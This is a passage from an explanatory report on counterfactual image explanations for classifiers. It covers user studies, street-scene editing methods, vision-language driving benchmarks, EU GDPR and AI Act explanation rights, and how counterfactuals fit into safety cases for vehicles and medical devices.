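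Counterfactual images had a clearer advantage in the better of the later studies, an experiment described in the systematic review. It assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a score back through the network to the pixels. The counterfactual group did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, none of the participants were medical experts, and a persuasive false explanation would also raise trust and satisfaction. In a simulated app for people with diabetes, which Delaney and colleagues also discuss, participants followed the advice even when it was incorrect, and counterfactual explanations did not improve their knowledge.

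Delaney and colleagues instead asked people to make the counterfactuals. They showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. The students saw, for example, that the network had labelled a 5 as a 3, and edited the picture with a digital pen and eraser to help the program get it right. The researchers told half of them to make the smallest possible change. In a pilot study, five more students did the same with 30 quick sketches of objects such as helicopters and pizzas. The researchers then ran four counterfactual methods on the same pictures.

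The students made much larger edits than the three methods that stay closest to the original picture. Those told to make minimal changes drew less than the others but still changed more than those three methods did. They also tended to add things rather than erase them. When the network had labelled a helicopter a mushroom, people drew rotor blades, while most of the methods changed a few pixels almost invisibly and REVISE found no counterfactual.

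The researchers tested how firmly each edit changed the network's answer by running the network many times with random parts switched off and averaging its confidence in the correct class.

| Source of the edit | Digits | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 |

People's edits were by far the most robust, partly because the software looks for small changes and stops near the decision boundary. But people scored worse than REVISE, 0.06 to 0.32, on one test of whether a digit resembles its neighbours in the data. The researchers also averaged all the students' edits of each picture before measuring them. Averaging can't have made the edits larger, since an average change is never bigger than the typical individual change, but it may have made them look more typical of the class.

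Delaney and colleagues call the students' edits the "ground truth" for counterfactual explanations. That term is reasonable if the aim is to find out what people would regard as a good explanation, but the edits aren't ground truth about the network. The students drew the features that make something look like a helicopter to a person, and they had no way of knowing which pixels had caused the network's mistake.

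The drawings are still useful as hypotheses. Running the network on an image with rotor blades added shows whether that edit is enough to change its answer, even if something else caused the original error. A developer could have experts draw such edits for the runway detector and test it on each one. This needs no generator, but it can't reveal shortcuts that the experts don't think to draw.

### Editing street scenes

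A street scene is harder to edit than a digit or a lesion because it contains many objects, any of which might affect the decision. Researchers at the car-parts supplier Valeo and their academic partners developed two methods to address this. STEEX, which Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022, divides a picture into regions such as road, vehicles and traffic lights, then changes the appearance of those regions while keeping the layout fixed. The user can restrict the search to particular regions, for instance to test whether changing only the traffic lights would switch the network's decision to driving on.

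STEEX keeps the layout fixed, so it can turn a red light green but can't move a parked van. OCTET, which Zemni and colleagues published in 2023, represents the scene as separate objects whose position and style the search can change independently. An engineer can therefore test separately whether a van's position and its colour affect the decision. Testing the colour is a good way to look for shortcuts, since it should make no difference.

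These methods showed less about driving models. The researchers explained networks that make simple decisions from a single camera image, such as whether the car can move forward, rather than the software in cars sold to the public. The counterfactuals often changed things a driver would also consider, such as traffic lights. This is mildly reassuring, but a generator trained on real streets, where green lights and moving traffic go together, would be expected to make such changes. Zemni and colleagues also ran a user study to test whether the images helped people understand a decision model, instead of relying on how realistic the images looked.

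Driving offers an unusually good way to test such hypotheses. A camera filming a junction may record the same street just before and just after the light changes. If a network's answer changes between those two frames while other traffic has barely moved, the engineer has evidence that doesn't depend on an image generator. She can collect hundreds of these pairs from ordinary recordings, but she still needs edited pictures for features that never change on their own, such as the colour of a van.

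### Driving answers without a picture

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models to answer questions about a scene. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie et al., 2025) tested 12 such models on DriveBench, a benchmark with 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs about perception, prediction, planning and behaviour. The researchers asked the questions with clean images, with images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog or camera faults, and with no image.

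The models often gave plausible answers even when the image was badly degraded or missing, apparently by relying on general knowledge about driving and hints in the question. For example, if someone asks what a car should do about the pedestrian ahead, a model can answer "slow down and be ready to stop" without seeing a pedestrian, because that is good advice on almost any street. A passenger who read that answer would have no reason to suspect that the camera had failed.

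Ordinary scores can hide a model's failure to use the picture. If most of the cars in a dataset drive straight on, a model that always predicts "straight on" will often be right. A judge who compares an answer's wording with that of a reference answer will also reward fluent generalities. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend measures that check whether an answer depends on the picture. They also found that models can, to some extent, recognise when a picture is degraded, which developers might use to trigger a warning.

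The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may rely more on the image. The test takes little enough work to repeat on each new version. An engineer asks the same question twice, once with the picture and once without. If the model's answer mentions "a pedestrian at the crossing" both times, its stated reason is not evidence that it detected one. She can then erase only the pedestrian from the picture, as in Ding and colleagues' test, and check whether the answer still mentions him.

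## Whether a counterfactual image meets a legal duty to explain

Most people affected by a classifier can't test it, so they depend on the explanation that the law requires others to give them. In the European Union, this duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. Neither law mentions counterfactual images or covers every classifier.

### Two articles of the GDPR

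Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such a decision if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Organisations may base such decisions on health or biometric data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

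Article 15(1)(h) also gives a person the right to ask the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process her data, for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The controller is usually the hospital or border agency, not the company that trained the network. Most methods for making counterfactual images need the network's weights, so a controller that wants to use these methods should secure access to the weights in its purchase contract.

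The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes fewer decisions than it seems to. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 may therefore still apply to a hospital whose radiologist signs whatever the software suggests, although the case concerned credit and it is uncertain how far the ruling extends to medicine.

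### Three articles of the AI Act

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that deployers, the organisations that use it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, how the system can help explain its output. The words "where applicable" allow for a system that produces no explanations, as long as deployers can still interpret its output.

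Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and resist the tendency to rely on it too much. Showing them an explanation doesn't prove that they can do these things. In Jabbour's study, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

Only Article 86 gives the affected person a right. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, this right also covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output.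 It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and other laws can restrict it.

### Dates and coverage

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, recruitment and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the original dates as August 2026 and August 2027.

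Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act took effect. But it covers only "high-risk" systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk won't apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A person who asks for an explanation under Article 86 today therefore has a weak claim, at least if the system is already in use.

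The exemption depends on when the first unit of a model reached the market, so a manufacturer can keep selling new units of an unchanged design without meeting the new requirements.

Coverage also depends on the product. The table shows the position once the postponed rules apply, leaving aside the exemption for older systems.

| System | AI Act Articles 13 and 14 | AI Act Article 86 | Other relevant rules |
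|---|---|---|---|
| Border camera that searches a watch list | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes | GDPR or the EU's police data directive |
| X-ray classifier | Yes, from August 2028, unless the Commission limits them | Not usually | Medical-device law and GDPR |
| Pedestrian detector in a car | No | No | Vehicle approval |
| Runway detector | No | No | Aviation law, with EASA's objectives as guidance |

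These articles do not cover vehicles and aircraft because the Act leaves them to their own product laws. Articles 13 and 14 still cover medical devices, but the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit those articles where medical-device law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify such cases, so it could narrow the requirements for an X-ray classifier before they apply.

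### What the product rules require

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to show that software performs reliably for its intended purpose, to control its risks and to give users the information they need to use it safely. It does not expressly require an explanation of individual results.

American rules are similar. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, however good its explanations are. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles on transparency, which include telling users about a device's logic when that information is available. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that labelling describe a model's inputs, outputs, performance and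 known limitations. A manufacturer could follow all of this without showing a doctor why the network classified a particular image as it did.

Vehicle approval is based on performance too. The EU has required automatic emergency braking for pedestrians in all new cars since July 2026. The manufacturer demonstrates on a test track that the car brakes for a pedestrian dummy, and gives the approval authority a description of the system's functions and safety concept. New cars also need an event data recorder, which stores details such as speed, braking and the state of the safety systems around the time of a crash. It doesn't store the camera images that an investigator would need to rerun the classifier.

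### The legal argument for counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the legal case for counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In one of their examples, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that £45,000 would have been enough. They argued that such a statement can help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what would have to change for a different result in future, without the bank having to disclose its algorithm.

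"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell) argues that the GDPR does not clearly require organisations to explain individual automated decisions. The words "an explanation of the decision" appear only in recital 71, part of the regulation's introduction, and recitals aren't binding. The paper therefore recommends counterfactuals as something organisations could offer even without a legal duty.

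In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice went further. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it claimed that trade secrecy protected it from having to tell her more.

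The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The controller must explain these even when they are complex, but providing a complex formula or describing every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The Court then came close to endorsing Wachter and colleagues' method. It said that the Austrian court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. There is also some support for using pictures to do this. Recital 58 of the GDPR recommends visualisation where appropriate, and the Court referred to official guidelines that call for "real, tangible examples".

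This support is limited. The Court said "could", left the decision to the Austrian court and confined the remark to profiling like that in the case. The remark also concerns whether the explanation is transparent and intelligible, not whether it is correct.

### Does "actually applied" require faithfulness?

The facts of the case suggest that even a clear explanation is not enough if it describes a different calculation from the one actually used. According to the Austrian court, the information CK received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that, if this was established, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how the actual profiling had produced its result and why that result differed from the one given to her.

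The Court said that the right exists mainly so that people can give their view of an automated decision and contest it. This supports the same conclusion, because someone who is given a false reason will contest the wrong thing.

The Court also compared translations of "meaningful information". The Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasise usefulness, the Romanian version relevance, and the Spanish and Polish versions importance. The English and German words can refer to both intelligibility and value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be intelligible but has little value to someone who wants to challenge the decision.

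It is less clear how much detail must be faithful. The judgment requires that people can understand which of their data the controller used. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used", but it isn't binding. Since the Court rejected a description of every step, a patient presumably doesn't need to know which filters in the network responded to her X-ray, but she does need to know if the answer depended on a hospital's mark on the image.

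In the earlier example of the opacity and the mark, a counterfactual image could satisfy one of the Court's statements and fail the other. The generator's picture correctly shows a variation that would change the result, but it hides that the mark contributed more to that change than the opacity did, so it misleads the patient about the principles actually applied. The requirement to explain those principles should take priority, because the Court mentioned varied data only as a possible way of explaining them.

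The right gives CK little way to check the explanation she receives. A court-appointed expert in Vienna had said that, to verify it, she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt this recommendation. If the controller claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. For an image classifier, the authority or court could appoint an expert to run the tests described earlier.

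### Objections and replies

*Dun & Bradstreet* is harder to apply to images because it concerned a credit file, whose entries have names. An applicant can understand what a higher income would mean, but nobody can interpret a change in one of three million pixel values. A controller can reduce this problem by naming the feature and giving its effect. In the pneumonia example, a patient can understand that removing only the mark lowers the estimated probability from 92% to 18%, even without seeing the film. A hospital would have a poor defence if it argued that its own mark isn't the patient's personal data, because the mark is part of her X-ray and she is entitled to know the principles applied to it.

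Wachter and colleagues' third aim, helping people change the next decision, makes little sense for most medical images. The loan applicant may be able to increase her income, but a patient can't change her lungs to get a different result. The other two aims still apply, and the Court said the main purpose of the right is to let people contest the decision. A patient who learns that the classifier relied on the mark can ask a radiologist to read the film again. In some other settings people can act on the counterfactual image, for instance by taking off their glasses before they are photographed.

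A more serious problem is that many counterfactuals exist and the organisation chooses which to show. If an image has five removable features, there are 31 combinations to remove. If eight of those change the result, the organisation can truthfully present the least embarrassing one and omit the other seven. Showing several, as Bender and colleagues recommend, helps only if the organisation doesn't choose them for its own benefit. It should commit to a selection rule before it runs the search and disclose how many alternatives it found.

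Developers can also build a model to produce misleading counterfactuals. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed this in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), using data on loans and violent crime. They trained models that seemed to require changes of similar size from different groups. But after a slight alteration to the input, the search found changes up to 20 times smaller that would give the favoured group a favourable result. An auditor who didn't know about the alteration would consider the model fair. Checking for the label flip wouldn't expose the manipulation, because the counterfactuals do change the model's answer.

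An auditor can defend against this by starting the search from many slightly altered copies of the input and using more than one search method. If the results differ greatly, she has reason to investigate, but this doesn't prove manipulation, because image models that nobody has manipulated may also give unstable results. A developer has to make a deliberate effort to build a model like Slack and colleagues', but can choose a convenient counterfactual from a list with almost no effort.

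In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that American lenders must give when they refuse credit. Both highlight a few features and withhold the rest. They are useful only under assumptions that people easily overlook:

- A change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do.
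- The training data are enough to put different features on a common scale.
- The features matter only to the decision in question.
- The model stays the same over time, has only two outcomes, and responds to each feature in one direction.

Several of these assumptions matter less when the explanation is about a past decision rather than advice for the next one. A software update in April doesn't make an explanation of a March decision false, provided the hospital has kept the March version. The problem of scale remains and is worse for images, because the distance measure determines whether adding a faint pattern or erasing a drain counts as the smaller edit. Whoever picks the measure can influence which explanation the patient gets, so the controller should disclose the measure.

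### A score for legal compliance

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to measure how well ten explanation methods suit the Act by rating each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. One of the researchers, a legal expert, grouped the Act's provisions into requirements, which the team then matched to these properties.

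For Article 86, they considered four properties mandatory. An explanation should mention only features that influenced the result, leave out none of those features, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and be short. They considered resistance to manipulation partly required and gave it half weight. Article 86 doesn't list any of these properties, so the selection is their interpretation of "clear and meaningful".

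The overall score is the average of three category scores. The method that represents ordinary counterfactuals is DiCE, which looks for several small changes that would alter a decision. It got 1 out of 5 for stability, because repeated runs give different answers, and 4 for resistance to manipulation. Its robustness score is therefore

$$\frac{1 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.5} = 0.40$$

Sovrano and colleagues publish only the top three methods in each category, but the rest can be calculated from their ratings and formula. In the table, Anchors produces short if-then rules, RuleSHAP combines rules with SHAP, and CEM looks for features whose presence or absence determines the answer. A higher simplicity score means a shorter explanation.

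| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

DiCE ties for third place. If it had scored 3 instead of 1 for stability, its overall score would have been 0.76, enough for second place. It does slightly worse on Articles 13 and 14, where the same calculation gives 0.61 and a tie for sixth. Sovrano and colleagues exclude it from Article 11, which requires technical documentation of the whole system, because DiCE explains one decision at a time.

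These figures are less precise than they look. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and the researchers revised them all after reviewing the literature. They warn that the scores are relative to the methods compared and don't prove compliance. SHAP's perfect faithfulness score is also hard to reconcile with its near-random results on images in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments.

None of the ten methods uses a generator to produce realistic counterfactual images. DiCE got full marks for mentioning only features that mattered, but a generator may also change unrelated parts of the picture. A generator-based method would therefore need its own rating, preferably based on tests with planted shortcuts and single-factor edits rather than on the literature.

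### A face-matching camera at a border

The traveller's rights depend on what the camera is for. An automatic passport gate compares her face with the photograph in her own document, a one-to-one comparison that the Act calls biometric verification. In Annex III, the biometrics entry excludes verification that only confirms a claimed identity, and the border-control entry excludes the verification of travel documents. If the gate rejects her, she therefore probably has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

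A camera that searches for her face in a watch list performs biometric identification, which Annex III covers. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* reports that the Omnibus didn't change the substance of Annex III. But a border authority that installs such a system before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may have until August 2030 to comply. If the camera is part of one of the EU's large border databases, the deadline can be as late as the end of 2030.

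Suppose the watch-list system reports a match at a similarity of 0.83, above the threshold of 0.80, and an officer detains the traveller. Under Article 86, the authority would have to explain what part the match played in the officer's decision and what else the decision was based on. It should disclose the score and threshold, and say whether anybody checked the match. Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm such an identification separately before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this at borders.

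A counterfactual image would add little to this explanation if the generator changed the shape of her face, because any system should stop reporting a match once the picture shows somebody else. An edit that removed only the glare from her glasses would be more useful, particularly if the similarity fell to 0.71. The officer could also test the effect of the glare without relying on a generator, by photographing her again without her glasses.

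The watch-list photograph is another person's data, at least if the match is wrong. Under the GDPR, the authority might therefore have to show the comparison to a court or regulator instead of the traveller. If police were searching for criminal suspects, the police data directive would normally apply instead. Its right of access doesn't include the logic of the decision, so Article 86 would matter more to her.

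### The X-ray classifier

If a radiologist has properly read a patient's film, the patient will usually have no claim under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the decision wasn't solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act won't help her either, unless the tool also falls within Annex III, which includes systems for emergency patient triage.

Her position is stronger if the software clears films by itself. Suppose it classifies her film as normal, no radiologist looks at it, and the hospital sends her home with a collapsed lung. This plausibly counts as a solely automated decision with a significant effect. The hospital also needs a legal basis for using her health data this way, such as her explicit consent.

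An explanation of the procedure should include the fact that no radiologist saw her film, the network's estimate of a 12% probability of a collapsed lung, and the hospital's rule of sending films to a radiologist only at 50% or more. A counterfactual image contains none of this, but it could reveal something about the principles the network applied. If adding a chest drain to her film raises the estimate from 12% to 70%, while the lung stays the same, the network was probably using the drain as a shortcut. She could then argue that the hospital was using a tool that tends to miss patients who haven't yet been treated.

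The hospital should test this with a control edit and on other films before giving it to her as an explanation. If the hospital can't access the model's weights, it can have someone edit the drain in the image by hand and record the new output.

### The pedestrian detector

A pedestrian whom a car fails to detect has no right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, because the Act leaves the regulation of cars to vehicle-approval law. The GDPR is unlikely to help. A recognisable image of her may be personal data, but the detector is only meant to detect pedestrians, not to assess them as individuals. A failure to brake probably isn't the kind of decision that Article 22 of the GDPR covers.

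Liability law may be more useful to her. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If she presents a plausible claim for compensation, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in an easily understandable form. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, but the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

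A counterfactual image could be part of the evidence in court. If the detector recognises the pedestrian once an expert brightens her coat in the recorded frame, the dark coat probably contributed to the failure. The other side's expert could repeat the edit and test alternatives, which a person who receives an explanation under the GDPR usually can't do. But a crash like the one in Tempe involves faults outside the classifier too, so the court would also need the recorded sequence of events.

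## Whether counterfactual images count as safety evidence

A counterfactual image that helps a court establish what caused a crash may be of little use to a carmaker, because it concerns a single picture. The carmaker has to show, before it sells the car, that such crashes will be acceptably rare.

### Claims, argument and evidence

Companies set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents its safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a common type of diagram. The diagram starts with a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until a piece of evidence, such as a test report, can support each. It also records the context, for instance the operating domain, and marks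 unfinished branches.

The argument matters as much as the evidence. If a detector finds 96% of the pedestrians in a test, the team still has to argue that the test pictures represent the roads where the car will drive, that 96% is enough, and that the brakes will respond in time. An assessor can challenge each claim separately.

### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed memory chip or a programming error, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a fault-free detector that misses a person in a dark coat. Shortcuts mostly fall under ISO 21448. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises that standard's procedure. Engineers identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the system in known hazardous scenarios, and then search for unknown ones. If too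 much risk remains, they change the system and start again.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. ISO considers AI too varied and fast-changing for detailed requirements that cover every use, so the document focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project. It covers the context of the argument, the categories of evidence, the balance between numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and periodic re-evaluation once the cars are on the road.

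Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The detector must detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins turns these requirements into a minimum score that the network must reach across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, and damage to the sign. People not involved in the development then assemble a separate set of test images.

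None of the verification steps Hawkins describes uses an explanation method. But one could be used for another ISO/PAS 8800 requirement he lists: verification must give confidence that the system has no unintended functionality. A network that recognises stop signs by the poles they stand on might pass every performance test and still fail this requirement.

Few companies seem to have a settled way of meeting ISO/PAS 8800. For their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed industry professionals and researchers. Some of them knew the specification, but formal frameworks for conforming to it were "largely absent" from their organisations.

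### Explanations inside the argument

Jia and colleagues looked for places in a safety case where explanations could serve as evidence. Their example is a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. It uses 25 measurements and patient details, not images.

During training, the researchers took a patient for whom one version of the network gave the wrong answer and calculated which training cases had contributed most to the error. These included patients who had needed their breathing tube put back within 48 hours. The researchers used this result to justify leaving such patients out of the training data.

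To support a claim that the network used medically sensible features, the researchers ranked the features by importance and found that the ranking agreed well with published evidence and clinicians' opinions. This agreement shows that the ranking is plausible, but the argument also needs evidence that it is faithful. In the diagram, the support for faithfulness is the researchers' reasons for choosing the ranking method. Tests with planted shortcuts and single-factor edits would make that support much stronger.

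Jia and colleagues use counterfactuals as evidence of robustness, meaning that small changes to the input don't alter the answer. For one patient, the network gave a score of 0.93 in favour of continued ventilation. The program DiCE found three altered versions of the patient's data that brought the score below 0.5, and each changed at least five features. Jia and colleagues treat this as a sign of robustness for that patient. They mark the robustness branch of their argument as unfinished, because a result for one patient can't establish that the network is robust.

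The evidence is weak even for that patient. A counterfactual proves that the decision boundary is no farther away than the altered input. A robustness claim requires proof that no smaller change would alter the answer, and a search for counterfactuals can miss smaller changes. The problem is worse for images. In the earlier X-ray example, erasing the drain produced a counterfactual at a distance of 11.2 from the original film, but a faint pattern flipped the label at 1.1. A team that measured robustness with realistic counterfactuals would have overestimated the distance to the boundary tenfold. Mathematical verification of the network can sometimes prove the minimum distance that a robustness claim requires.

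### SAFEXPLAIN

The EU-funded SAFEXPLAIN project, which ran from October 2022 to September 2025, tried to make neural networks fit for safety-critical use in cars, trains and spacecraft. According to *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, its description on the EU research portal CORDIS, the project would develop new ways to explain "whether predictions can be trusted", which is a different question from why the network made them.

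The SAFEXPLAIN project's first official report, CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI*, describes three checks. The first tests whether the input differs from the training data, as when a dog appears in front of a system trained only on people. The second tests whether the network is reliable on familiar input. The third tests whether the picture contains enough information, which it may not if objects overlap. The project's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) ran in a driving simulator. One module used rules to decide when to brake, while another monitored the quality of perception and looked for anomalies.

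These safeguards are useful, and a safety case can cite tests of them. But a detector that recognises people by their shadows could pass all three checks on a sunny day, and an engineer would discover this only by changing the shadow.

### Finding hazards

Counterfactual images are most useful for finding hazards, because one confirmed example is enough to show that a failure can happen. If erasing a pedestrian's shadow makes the detector miss her, the team can add "pedestrian without a visible shadow" to the list of possible triggering conditions that the search for unknown hazards under ISO 21448 is supposed to produce. The audit of skin-lesion classifiers used counterfactuals in much the same way.

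Before relying on a counterfactual image that suggests the detector misses people under cloudy skies, the team should photograph people in those conditions to check whether it also misses them in real pictures. The team should then work out what the car would do, since missing a person in one frame may not matter if the detector finds her in the next.

A search that finds no faults is much weaker evidence, because auditors in the planted-shortcut studies often missed faults when they didn't know what to look for. In a safety case, the team can therefore say that it searched with a particular method and dealt with what it found, but not that no other hazards exist.

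### Generating test cases

Real images of rare conditions are hard to collect. In Hawkins's example, the dataset has too few images with heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. They use simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and inspect a random sample of the generated images. Counterfactual methods could add images near the decision boundary, where a small change in the scene might cause a mistake.

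Each counterfactual image needs a correct label. If the generator fades a pedestrian until the detector stops detecting her, the image may no longer show a pedestrian, in which case the detector has made no error. Someone who doesn't know the detector's output should label the image.

The failure rate on such pictures is also meaningless as an estimate of performance on the road. The search continues until the label flips, so 500 successful searches produce 500 flips, however good the detector is. To measure a rate, the team has to choose the edit first and apply it to randomly selected frames. Suppose that the detector misses 9% of pedestrians after an edit that darkens their coats, and 3% of pedestrians in lighter clothes. If one pedestrian in ten wears a dark coat, the overall rate is

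$$0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 9\% = 3.6\%$$

The edited pictures supply only the 9%. The team has to learn how common dark coats are by observing traffic.

For the operating domain, Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Each counterfactual image belongs to only one of them. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in every combination, the team would need about 300 images of each, with no failures, or some 518,000 altogether. The dataset in his example has about 52,000 images, for 43 classes of sign. Even if the team leaves out combinations that can't occur and concentrates on the most dangerous ones, a few dozen counterfactuals cover very little of the domain.

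### Supporting a claim about the right features

A convincing counterfactual image does not establish that a detector relies on the right features. For example, a generator may remove a pedestrian from an image, after which the detector stops reporting one. The generator probably removed her shadow as well, so the detector may have been responding to the shadow. Even a clean edit would show only that her presence was necessary for the detection in that image.

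The claim covers every decision in the operating domain, so the team should replace it with one it can test, such as "Erasing only the shadow loses fewer than 1% of detections." An independent team can check this new claim on randomly selected frames with the single-factor test described earlier.

That addresses one suspected shortcut. To show that shortcuts of any kind are rare, auditors need to sample decisions at random, examine counterfactuals for each one, and test whatever looks suspicious.

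### How many decisions an audit needs

The calculation for the pilot's 300 simulated approaches also works for an audit. If auditors always recognise a shortcut and find none in *n* independent decisions, the 95% upper bound on the proportion *p* of decisions that depend on one is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 decisions, the bound is again about 1%. To lower it to 0.01%, the auditors would need to check about 30,000 decisions and find no shortcuts.

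If the audit catches only a proportion *s* of shortcuts, the auditors see them at a rate of *sp*, and the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{s\,n}$$

With *s* = 0.6, the 1% becomes about 1.7%, and a bound of one in 10,000 takes about 50,000 decisions.

The 60% detection rate is an estimate. If it comes from auditors finding 12 of 20 planted shortcuts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 39%, and the bound would then be about 2.5%. It is therefore worth planting more shortcuts to estimate the rate more precisely.

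The auditors should take one frame from each of 300 separate encounters, because 300 consecutive frames from one drive show the same few people in the same light and don't count as independent decisions. If the auditors find a shortcut and the developers retrain the network, the audit has to start again with new frames.

An audit puts an upper limit on how often the network decides for a bad reason, but the safety case also needs to establish how often the network is wrong. These rates can differ. In the pneumonia archive, the classifier relied on the hospital's mark for every film and was always right. A detector that uses no shortcut can still miss people because they are too far away.

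### Validated performance without explanations

One response is to drop explanations and rely on performance. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody understands. He argues that careful validation of a system's accuracy matters more than an explanation of how it works. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also recommend thorough validation in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), because they doubt that current explanation methods can justify individual decisions. One of their objections, as Jia and colleagues summarise it, is that an explanation describes what the model does without showing that the model is right to do it.

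Borg and colleagues show that a team can write a whole safety case for a network that doesn't explain its outputs. The network is part of SMIRK, a system that uses radar and a camera to brake for pedestrians in a simulator. The safety case has 34 items of evidence, including requirements, data records and test results.

Only performance tests can establish a failure rate, as London and Ghassemi and colleagues rightly argue, but a test measures performance only on pictures like those in the test. The COVID-19 classifiers did well on X-rays from their own sources, and DeGrave and colleagues warned that some shortcuts can still work on images from another hospital. The developers should have collected better test data, but they first had to discover which data were missing, and explanations helped researchers do that.

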